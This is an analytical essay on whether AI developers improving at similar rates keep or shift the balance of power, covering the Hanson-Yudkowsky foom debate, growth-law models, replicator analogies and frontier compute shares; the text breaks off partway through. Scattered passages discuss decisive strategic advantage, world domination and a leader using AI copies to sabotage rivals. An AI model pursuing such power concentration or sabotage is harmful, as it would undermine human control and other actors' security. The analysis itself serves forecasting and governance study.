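# Whether similar self-improvement rates among AI developers preserve or shift the balance of power

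## The question and three ways to measure a lead

Several AI developers and states now use AI systems to speed up the research that produces better AI systems. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, whether or not people are in the loop. Because each improvement can help with the next, a developer that is slightly ahead might eventually be able to dominate the others, but the others' improvements compound too. If everyone improves at similar rates, it is unclear whether a small lead stays small, fades, or grows until one actor holds most of the power. Much of the disagreement about this comes from people measuring the lead differently.

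Suppose two developers, A and B, each double their capability every year. A starts at 2 on some agreed scale and B starts at 1.

| Year | A | B | Capability ratio | Absolute gap | Clock-time lead | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 year | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 year | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 year | 67% |
| 5 | 64 | 32 | 2 | 32 | 1 year | 67% |
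| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 | 1 year | 67% |

After ten years, the absolute gap between A and B has grown from one unit to 1,024. By that measure alone, A is much further ahead, but it is still exactly twice as capable as B, and B still needs exactly one year to reach A's current level.

The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's, on a stated measure. The absolute gap is the leader's level minus the follower's. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A's share of the total adds little information when there are only two developers, but it matters when there are many. If A is at 2 and each of ten rivals is at 1, A's ratio to each rival is still 2, but its share is 2 out of 12, or about 17%.

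When both developers grow at the same constant rate, a short formula links two of these measures:

clock-time lead = log(capability ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If both developers double their capability each year, the yearly growth factor is 2 and a capability ratio of 2 is a lead of one year. The same ratio is a lead of about 1.7 years if both grow by 50% a year, and of three months if both double every three months. How much more capable a one-year lead makes the leader also depends heavily on the growth rate. The leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower if both grow by 50% a year, and 16 times as capable if both double every three months.

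This is why some writers treat short delays as serious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The same reasoning applies in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the best open-source systems in the scenario trail the leading companies by a year or two, and the explosion also lasts only a year or two, so the open systems have barely begun their own rapid improvement when the leaders pass the human level.

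The clock-time lead has one advantage over the other measures. It does not depend on the units of capability, and there is no agreed unit of AI capability. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom for never defining intelligence in a quantifiable way. Suppose a test reports the base-2 logarithm of capability instead of capability itself. A then scores 2 after one year and 11 after ten, while B scores 1 and 10. The absolute gap now stays at 1 and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.1, but B is still one year behind because nothing about the developers has changed.

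A lead measured in clock time doesn't show how much difference a year makes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. If a rival runs one year behind, the leader's IQ is always three times the rival's, but that lead matters little at 15 to 5 and may matter much more at 200 to 66.

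Worth here means power, and the balance of power is the distribution among actors of the ability to coerce others and resist coercion. For states, an analysis published by OpenAI covers deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and how well a state can understand and adapt to a changing strategic environment. AI capability plausibly contributes to all of these, but nobody knows at what rate, so a constant capability ratio does not by itself guarantee a constant balance of power.

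### What "similar rates" can mean

People who say that rivals improve at similar rates can have quite different things in mind, and the differences matter for the answer.

The simplest reading is the one in the table, that both developers grow by the same proportion per unit of time. The ratio between them then cannot change. If both growth rates later rise by the same amount, the ratio stays the same but the clock-time lead shrinks.

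A second reading is that the rivals share a growth law, the rule that determines how fast an actor improves given its current level. People often mean this when they say that everyone is "on the same curve". Two actors that share a law can still grow at different rates if they are at different levels. If the law sets the yearly growth rate at 10% times the current level, then A, at level 2, grows by 20% in the first year, while B, at level 1, grows by 10%. The ratio of A's level to B's increases from the start, and the rivals are "similar" only in the sense that B would grow as fast as A if it were at A's level.

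Recursive self-improvement makes a shared law of this kind at least conceivable, because capability feeds back into the speed of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this loop across a whole research and development system, and its main quantities are ones a growth law has to contain. The gain is how much a more capable AI raises the productivity of later research, after losses along the development pipeline. There is also a delay before that gain results in better research, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. Growth is slowed by what the first paper calls frontier hardness, the tendency of further improvements to become harder as capability advances. A shared law favours whoever is ahead if the gain outpaces the hardening, because growth then accelerates, and favours whoever is behind if the hardening outpaces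 the gain. Two developers with identical growth this year could differ in all of these quantities, so equal rates now are weak evidence of equal rates later.

The third reading adds luck. Suppose that each year each developer has an even chance of quadrupling its capability or making no progress, which averages out to one doubling a year for both. After the first year, there is a one-in-four chance that A is at 8 and B is still at 1, and the same chance that A is still at 2 and B is at 4. The ratio between them may therefore have quadrupled, or their order may have flipped, even though their average rates are identical. An observer who saw only that year would probably look for a cause other than luck.

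### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The question took its current shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), a book also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects the posts, the transcript and some later material. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. They mainly disagreed about whether this rapid improvement would be local. Hanson describes a local explosion as one that begins with one AI system and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale, in a passage from his later book *The Age of Em* reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of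 Em*.

Hanson thought this unlikely because progress anywhere depends on progress everywhere else. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve each other, keeps the results to itself and then suddenly comes to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a team explicitly devoted to building tools for building better tools. Engelbart foresaw much of modern computing, but his team never came to dominate any industry and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that a group loses access to those insights when it isolates itself to protect its secrets. He also noted that the gap between winners and losers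 was much smaller in the farming and industrial revolutions than in earlier transitions such as the origin of life, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. On this account, rivals improve at similar rates because they rely largely on the same advances.

Yudkowsky replied that this interdependence is a feature of present technology and could end. He argued that earlier inventors improved their tools but not the human brain that did the inventing, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the inventor. The more of its own supply chain and research a project brings in-house, the more of its gains it can compound privately, and the less stable a race becomes "even if all the actors start out in roughly the same place". He illustrated this with software copies of human researchers that run 10,000 times faster than people, in a world where machines can build almost anything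 immediately. One state finds a way to make its copies think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. In those fifty minutes, its copies do about a year of research, plus another half-year's worth because of the speed-up, and find a couple more improvements of the same size. The state's lead is less than an hour in clock time, but the ratio of its capability to its rivals' is already large and growing.

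It is an extreme example, and Yudkowsky said he did not expect that particular future. He also granted that the advantage would not cascade much if most of the research any group used came from outside it, which puts him closer to Hanson than the tone of the debate suggests. In a comment, Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology. In the first, no one pulls ahead even if rivals hoard their advances. In the second, hoarding lets one rival win by compound interest, but sharing prevents it. In the third, which has "upward cliffs", a single discovery gives its owner the option of taking over no matter how much everyone had shared before. He placed molecular nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third. Hanson answered that almost any technology can look like winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way. He said a claim that AI is far worse than every earlier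 technology needs its own argument, and he did not think he had been given one.

They also disagreed about how much growth to expect. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting roughly sixty doublings in a week, far outside what growth economists or most AI researchers would accept. Yudkowsky said a week was not essential and that his argument would also hold for an explosion lasting two years. Neither assumed that rivals would keep growing at equal rates. Hanson offered a reason why the rates should stay close, and Yudkowsky offered a reason why they might diverge from an almost equal start. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view as saying that a system with a faster growth rate "eventually wins". That is true as arithmetic, but it leaves open how a project gets the faster rate and keeps it.

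In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the feared outcome its standard name, a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). The definition concerns power and sets no particular ratio or number of months. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the reasoning that a project gains such an advantage if the gap between it and the next project is big enough, and that a faster takeoff makes the gap bigger. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead. If progress accelerates during the takeoff, a project that starts just behind the leader can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, as in the one-year-behind arithmetic.

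Grace's page also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who later took over Hanson's side of the argument. Christiano wrote that new technologies typically spread, and that a small group with a technical edge will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined unless its edge outweighs the difference in size. He was in effect measuring the leader's share of the total, while Bostrom was measuring its gap over the runner-up. The same project can rank high on one measure and low on the other.

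### Companies, states and blocs

The 2008 debate was mostly about small projects. People today compare large companies, states, and blocs of allied states, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

A company is subject to a legal order it does not control, and it usually earns money by letting others use what it has built. The economist Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, points out that if one company's models train their successors through several generations, a fast follower might use the latest release to train the next one and skip most of the expense, unless the leader keeps its best models to itself. Selling access also spreads power. Grace notes that copies of one AI could outproduce the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties would control them. A company that did pull far ahead might also soon lose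 control to its government. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would probably nationalise it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. It also argues that even a superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, China is only a few months behind the United States, and the leading country still gains a decisive advantage by default.

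For blocs, the best-known statement comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for keeping advanced chips out of China. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he wrote that if China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most capable models. Because AI systems can help make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He said it was unclear whether such a world would last.

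Comparing countries instead of companies changes the numbers as well as the politics. Suppose A and B from the table are in the same country, and a foreign developer, C, starts at 0.5 and also doubles every year. A leads B by one year and holds 57% of the three developers' total. The country leads its foreign rival by two years and holds 86%. B could overtake A without shrinking the country's lead over C.

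## Developers that follow the same growth law

Suppose two AI developers don't affect each other through copying, trade, poaching staff or anything else, and neither has better luck. Both follow the same growth law, dx/dt = f(x), where x is a developer's capability and dx/dt is the speed at which it rises, so each developer's speed depends only on its current capability. No real pair of AI developers is this isolated, but the case shows how the feedback loop alone affects a lead.

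A's lead over B in clock time never changes. When B reaches the level A has today, it will improve from there exactly as A did, so a one-year delay stays one year however fast both improve. The delay is the integral of 1/f(x) from B's level to A's.

The capability ratio can change, though. Its growth rate is the difference between the two developers' growth rates:

growth rate of (A ÷ B) = f(A)/A − f(B)/B

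Because A is at the higher level, the ratio widens if f(x)/x rises with x, holds steady if it is constant, and narrows if it falls. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) applies the same rule to rival populations of self-copying molecules. The absolute gap grows whenever f(x) itself rises with x, so it can keep growing while the ratio shrinks towards 1.

In recursive self-improvement, a developer's growth speeds up as its capability rises. When two developers follow the same growth law, the leader reaches the faster growth first, so the ratio of its capability to the follower's increases, while the follower stays the same length of time behind. An outside boost to both at once, such as cheaper chips, would shorten that delay instead.

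The f(x)/x rule, like the ratio itself, depends on the units used to measure capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks roughly linear in Elo, the standard chess rating, but exponential in playing strength, because Elo is the logarithm of that strength.

### From linear to hyperbolic growth

Most models use growth laws of the form dx/dt = k·x^r, where the exponent r sets how strongly current capability affects further progress. For these laws, f(x)/x = k·x^(r−1), which falls as x grows if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1. In the table, both developers have k = 1, and A starts at 1.1 and B at 1.0.

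| r | Type of growth | A and B at t = 0.9 | Capability ratio at t = 0.9 | Clock-time lead throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2.0 and 1.9 | 1.05 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 2.25 and 2.10 | 1.07 | 0.098 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.71 and 2.46 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 110 and 10 | 11 | 0.091 |

All four time leads are about the same length, but the ratios differ widely. With r = 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.002 by t = 100, although the absolute gap grows from 0.1 to about 5. With r = 1, A stays 10% ahead indefinitely.

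With r = 2, the solution is x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting level. At t = 0.9, A has reached 1.1 ÷ 0.01, or 110, and B has reached 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. A's level goes to infinity at t = 0.909, when B has reached only 11, and B's goes to infinity at t = 1. The ratio between them grows without limit from a 10% head start, while A's lead in time stays at 0.091.

As Ord points out, people who use such models expect them to stop fitting at some point before infinity, and the practical question is how much growth happens before they do.

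### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

With laws of the form k·x^r, any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote, but Ord shows that this need not happen under other growth laws. If dx/dt = f(x), the time needed to grow from x₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) over that range, and there is an asymptote only if this integral is finite. For dx/dt = x·log x it is infinite, even though the proportional growth rate, f(x)/x = log x, keeps rising. Capability then follows x₀^(e^t), which is double-exponential growth, meaning that the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. Ord suggests this could happen if x is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of x because they learn a little from each other's work. Total progress would then be proportional to x·log x.

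Under this law a 10% lead becomes a ratio of 1.1^(e^t), which reaches 1.3 after one unit of time, 2 after two, 6.8 after three and about 180 after four. Capability itself grows much faster than this ratio. If A starts at 11 and B at 10, B is at 10^20 by the time A is 6.8 times as capable. It is fairer to compare growth laws at the point where B has grown tenfold. The ratio is then still 1.1 under exponential growth, 1.21 under x·log x, and 11 under the hyperbolic law in the table. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential and still leave a small lead small over a very large range of capability.

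This makes it hard to predict a race's future from its recent past. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next. Ord notes that this pattern would have no vertical asymptote if it continued. The ratio of the leader's capability to that of a rival one month behind would be about 1.05 after the first month, 3 after a year and 10 after two years. That gap is serious, but far smaller than in the hyperbolic case.

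### The length of a generation

These laws treat improvement as continuous, but developers train a model, use it for research and then train another. If each cycle takes the same time, growth can't become infinite by any finite date, because only a finite number of generations fit before then and each adds a finite amount. The law f(x) = x² then gives double-exponential rather than hyperbolic growth. If A starts at 1.1 and B at 1.0, four generations bring them to about 4,437 and 1,806, a ratio of only about 2.5.

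For a vertical asymptote, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continued in the same way, don't meet this condition because their sum grows without limit. Generations of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year do, because together they never take more than a year. Once the condition is met, the size of each improvement hardly matters, since adding one unit of capability per generation is enough to reach infinity. Even multiplying capability enormously in each generation isn't enough if the condition isn't met.

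Ord says briefly that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a developer a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. His model implies that a lead shorter than one generation gives an advantage only part of the time, but that the advantage grows if generations shorten. Suppose developer A releases every new model one month before developer B releases its equivalent. If a generation takes six months and doubles capability, A is twice as capable as B for one month in six and equally capable for the other five. If generations shorten to a week and still double capability, A's one-month lead covers about four generations, so A is about 16 times as capable.

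A's lead can also be a slightly better model on the same release schedule, as with the starting levels of 1.1 and 1.0. In that case, if a better model always leads to a better successor, B's next model is always better than A's current one, so B passes A's current level within one generation. The size of A's lead in time then depends on how long a generation lasts, and its lead in capability depends on how much each generation improves.

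Ord describes a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff that shows the extreme case. AI does the work of doubling computing speed, and each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the infinite series ends after four years. A rival one month behind would have finished only five doublings by then. One month is a small fraction of the time the first doubling takes, but the leader completes infinitely many doublings in the final month.

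Ord doubts that real generation times can shrink this far. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique would take decades. The very short loops probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks it plausible that growth would start as exponential at human speed, accelerate for a period, become exponential at machine speed, and then level off.

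A rival that stays three months behind the leader has a larger capability gap when growth is faster. If capability doubles every year at human speed, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month at machine speed, the leader is 8 times as capable, and the ratio stays at 8 until progress starts to level off. Ord proposes that regulators might require leading labs to report their generation times, which would also help outsiders judge how much more capable a lead of a few months makes a developer.

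### Would software progress accelerate?

Whether f(x)/x rises in AI research is partly an empirical question. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate whether it does in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They assume that AI does all AI research and that the amount of hardware is fixed, so only better software can drive progress.

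Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before: 2, 6, 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In the other version, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency grows without limit as the total time approaches eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

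They estimate how many times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. These returns to research are different from the exponent r in the table, although both have their dividing line at 1. If the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with returns of 0.7, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days with returns of 3.

The data come from human research. For image recognition, the research group Epoch estimated returns of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised the figure for AI software to between 1 and 4, because these measures miss improvements made after the main training run and most gains in what models can do. They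 then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have needed that growth to run their experiments. The final range includes values below and above 1, so the ratio could widen, but their evidence doesn't show that it will.

They also expect the time needed to train each new system to delay an explosion more than prevent it, since developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, for example, a developer could cut training time to a third and still put a tenfold gain into a better model. Ord's point about generation time applies here, because developers can't keep shortening training if training times reach a minimum.

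Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They held compute constant and started when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median guess was that this would immediately make software progress eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. They gave about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating, at least at first.

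Overall, they put about a 60% chance on more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, happening within one year, and about a 20% chance on more than ten years. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software.

Davidson and Houlden don't model followers, but their figures imply how much less effective compute a rival would have if it followed the same growth law six months behind the leader. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as it has recently, the leader has about three times as much as the rival. Once both have settled into a faster pace, the leader has about 32 times as much if each year brings three years of progress at the recent pace, and about 100,000 times as much if each year brings ten.

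Much of this widening could come from the jump in growth rate at full automation. The leader crosses that threshold first, and its software improves faster than the rival's until the rival crosses too. In their units, software recently doubled every three months, so a three-month lead is a ratio of 2. If both developers' software then doubles eight times as fast, a three-month lead equals eight doublings, or a ratio of 256.

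The acceleration after that point may add little to a lead. Their median returns to research are 1.2. Combined with their assumption about how much less researchers achieve when many work in parallel, this gives a growth law with an exponent of about 1.05. At that exponent, a 10% lead grows to only 21% after the follower has improved a millionfold. If returns are 2.5, which is near their median for the cases where progress accelerates, the exponent is about 1.18 and the leader ends up at about 3.6 times the follower's level. Both results overstate the widening, since in the full model returns fall as software improves.

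I wouldn't lean on the exact numbers, and neither do the authors, who call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The median of 1.2 is based on Epoch's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. Allowances for capability gains and later-stage training raise that figure to 4, and allowances for fixed hardware and for easy improvements running out by 2030 lower it to 1.2. Each allowance is a judgement, and a modest change to any of them could move the result across the dividing line.

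### What a ceiling changes

Software can't improve without limit on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden guess that the limit lies 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that fully automates AI research, and call this one of their most uncertain assumptions. Near the limit, f(x) falls to zero, so f(x)/x falls too, and the leader slows down while the follower is still improving quickly. If both developers have the same limit, the ratio between them returns to 1, however large it was before.

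In the table's hyperbolic case, a higher ceiling on growth makes the leader's advantage larger but doesn't make it last longer. If growth stops at 100, A reaches the ceiling at t = 0.899, when B is at 9.9, so the ratio peaks at about 10. B reaches the ceiling 0.091 later, and the two are then equal. If the ceiling is 1,000, the ratio peaks at about 92, but B still arrives 0.091 after A.

The follower catches up only if nothing interrupts it. During the delay, the leader may have a far larger and more capable research workforce. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute might give a developer 1,000 times as many AI copies, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. On that basis, 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts would become 30 million superhuman ones. The leader could use them to sabotage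 the follower, or to start building chips and robots faster than the follower can. In either case, the developers would no longer be isolated from each other, as the argument assumes, so the follower would no longer be guaranteed to catch up on time.

Developers may also have different ceilings. Ord lists several limits that could stop an explosion well short of the best possible intelligence, including the type of hardware, the type of algorithm, the available training data and flaws in the AI that started the process. A leader with a poor algorithm could stall and be passed by a follower with a better one, or could stay ahead indefinitely if its own algorithm is better.

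### The same laws in replicating molecules

Researchers on the origin of life have studied these growth laws for decades, because early molecules that copied themselves would have competed under them. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) describes a scheme by the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith that uses the same formula, k·x^r. The scheme gives "survival of everybody" when r is below 1, survival of the fittest when r equals 1, and "survival of the common" when r is above 1, meaning that whichever type is already plentiful wins.

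Some self-copying molecules grow slower than exponentially because a new copy tends to stick to the strand it came from, and a stuck pair can't replicate. The more abundant a type is, the larger the share of its strands that is stuck, so rare types grow proportionally faster. In many laboratory replicators this gives an exponent of about 0.5. Varga and Szathmáry proved that all competing types then survive. If their rate constants are equal, Karev and Koonin's formula implies that they end up with equal shares whatever they started with, just as the ratio between two developers tends to 1.

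Meszéna and Szathmáry note that this coexistence holds only if each type is held back by its own abundance. If the total abundance of all types slows them all equally, a rare type has no advantage. By analogy, diminishing returns favour a trailing AI developer when each developer works through its own sequence of increasingly hard problems, but not when the whole field's progress makes research harder for everyone at once.

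In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) argue that unlimited coexistence is an artefact of the simple formula, in which a type's growth rate rises without limit as the type gets rarer, so nothing can die out. When they modelled the pairing of strands directly, they found firm limits on how many types can coexist. They also found that a single exponential replicator absorbs any increase in the total concentration, even if it copies itself more slowly than the others, and can eventually take over. Chance alone need not destroy coexistence, since most types survived in the simulations of *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* when populations were large and replication rates differed little.

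Hyperbolic growth appears in the hypercycle, which the chemist Manfred Eigen proposed in 1971 and developed with Peter Schuster. A hypercycle is a ring of molecules in which each helps the next to replicate, so in the simplest case growth is proportional to the square of the concentration. *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) explains that once one hypercycle dominates, a newcomer can hardly displace it, even with a much higher growth rate. Eigen and Schuster thought this "once-for-ever" selection might explain why life has a single genetic code.

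A hypercycle's growth per molecule is its rate constant times its concentration, so a newcomer with a rate constant ten times the incumbent's still needs more than one-eleventh of the total to win. With equal constants, it needs more than half. However, according to *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, an ordinary exponential replicator can invade from a tiny share if it copies itself fast enough.

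The chemical models usually hold the total concentration constant by washing out some of every type, so a type that grows too slowly disappears. An isolated developer does not face this danger. Without the constraint, a hyperbolic replicator reaches its own asymptote at a time of 1 ÷ (k·x₀), a result that *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators* (Piñero and Solé, 2018) also gives. A rival that started 10% lower gets there only slightly later. Hyperbolic growth makes the first mover's win permanent in the chemical models because the competitors share a limited space. Two AI developers would be in a similar position if the leader could use its temporary advantage to take the chips, energy or customers that the follower needs to keep growing.

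## Small differences in growth rate and differences due to chance

Suppose instead that both developers grow exponentially, but A grows slightly faster than B. If they start level, the capability ratio after t years is

A ÷ B = e^((gA − gB)t)

Here gA and gB are the growth exponents, the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. If A grows fourfold a year and B grows threefold, their exponents are 1.39 and 1.10. The difference is 0.29, so the ratio of A to B rises by a third each year. If A starts ahead, the initial ratio multiplies the whole expression.

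A's share of the two developers' total, s, follows from the ratio, because s ÷ (1 − s) equals A ÷ B. The logarithm of that quantity rises at the constant speed gA − gB, and differentiating it gives

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(gA − gB)

The term s(1 − s) is largest when A and B are equal and close to zero when either holds almost everything, so A's share follows an S-curve. If A grows fourfold a year and B threefold, A takes about 8 years to go from 1% to 10%, another 15 to reach 90%, and 8 more to reach 99%, even though the ratio of A to B rises by a third every year. A share that barely changes is therefore poor evidence that two actors are growing at the same rate.

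When there are many developers, each one's share of the total grows at its own exponential growth rate minus the average rate across all developers, weighted by their shares. This average rises as faster-growing developers take up more of the total. A developer that triples every year will therefore gain share while most others are doubling, then lose share once a rival that quadruples every year has become large, even though its own growth rate never changed.

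### Doublings matter more than years

If B grows tenfold a year and A's growth exponent is 10% higher, A grows about 12.6-fold a year. A would have this edge if it finished every round of improvement in 91% of the time B takes. The ratio of A to B is then B's total growth raised to the power 0.1, so it rises by about 7% each time B doubles, however long a doubling takes.

| B's growth | Ratio after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | A's clock-time lead after 10 years |
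|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1 year |
| Doubling every year | 1.07 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 year |
| Tenfold every year | 1.26 | 3.2 | 10 | 1 year |

If B grows tenfold a year, it doubles 33 times in ten years, but at 2% a year a single doubling takes 35 years. So when one mature economy's growth rate is 10% higher than another's, the difference can go unnoticed for a generation, while the same difference between two AI developers could decide which is larger within a few years. A's lead measured in time is the same in every row, because a growth rate 10% higher than B's puts A another year ahead every ten years, however fast B grows.

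If AI research speeds up both developers equally, an existing edge in growth rate matters more. Going from doubling to tenfold growth raises the ten-year ratio between A and B from 2 to 10, even though A's proportional edge stays the same. This holds only if the edge is proportional. If A's exponent exceeded B's by a fixed amount, the ratio would grow at the same speed however fast the field was moving.

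### Frontier companies and the world's compute

Compute is a real example, because analysts can estimate both how much AI companies have and how much exists worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and that their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share would then double in 2.5 years and pass 80% within five.

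The starting share of 20% is at the top of Epoch's estimate of 15–20% for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave median estimates equivalent to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. If chips take a quarter of a year to install, the world had the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s in operation, and the two companies' combined share was 18%. The share was 24% if installation takes two quarters, because fewer chips would have been running. Starting from 15% instead of 20% would only delay every later figure by exactly one year.

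The growth rates are a bigger problem. The world's total compute includes the two companies' compute, so if theirs quadruples each year while the total triples, everyone else's must grow more and more slowly. Once the two companies hold 79% of the total, everyone else's compute must start shrinking, and after 5.6 years the two companies' share would pass 100%, which is impossible. The share equation avoids this by comparing the two companies with everyone else instead of with the total.

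| Years from start | Share if the world's total triples yearly | Share if everyone else's compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 51% |
| 7.5 | Impossible | 68% |
| 10 | Impossible | 82% |

The slower path has a problem too, because the world's total compute has to grow at an increasing rate, from 3.2-fold a year at the start to 3.5-fold after five years. Epoch calls its projection a naive illustration and expects it to fail for a similar reason. Once the leading companies use most of the world's compute, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Long contracts also tie up some of the remaining compute, although a company can still buy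 access. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that belonged to its competitor xAI.

Later figures suggest that the squeeze could come sooner. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold a year. If the two companies' compute still quadrupled each year, their share would rise from 20% to 100%, which is impossible, in 3.7 years. It is unclear whether they are still growing that fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would turn threefold growth in spending into nearly fourfold growth in compute, but the price of renting them rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

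### When only luck differs

Chance can produce large differences even when every actor has the same average growth rate. In the first section's example, each developer has an even chance each year of quadrupling or making no progress. If a large number of developers all start at 1, half are at 4 after a year and hold 80% of the total. After two years, a quarter are at 16 and hold 64% of the total, though they were no better than the others. Their second lucky year multiplied what they gained in the first.

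The French economist Robert Gibrat proposed a general version in 1931 to explain why company sizes are so unequal. According to *Scaling behavior in economics*, Gibrat assumed that a company's growth rate doesn't depend on its size, that its growth is uncorrelated from one year to the next, and that companies don't interact. The logarithm of each company's size then follows a random walk. The variances of the yearly shocks to that logarithm add up, so if each shock has a standard deviation of σ, the variance of log size across companies that started equal is σ²t after t years.

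The effective number of competitors measures how concentrated the field has become. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so ten equal companies give 10, and the number falls as some pull ahead. For the five AI developers in Epoch's September estimates (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI), it is about 4.5, so compute was still spread close to evenly among them at the end of 2025.

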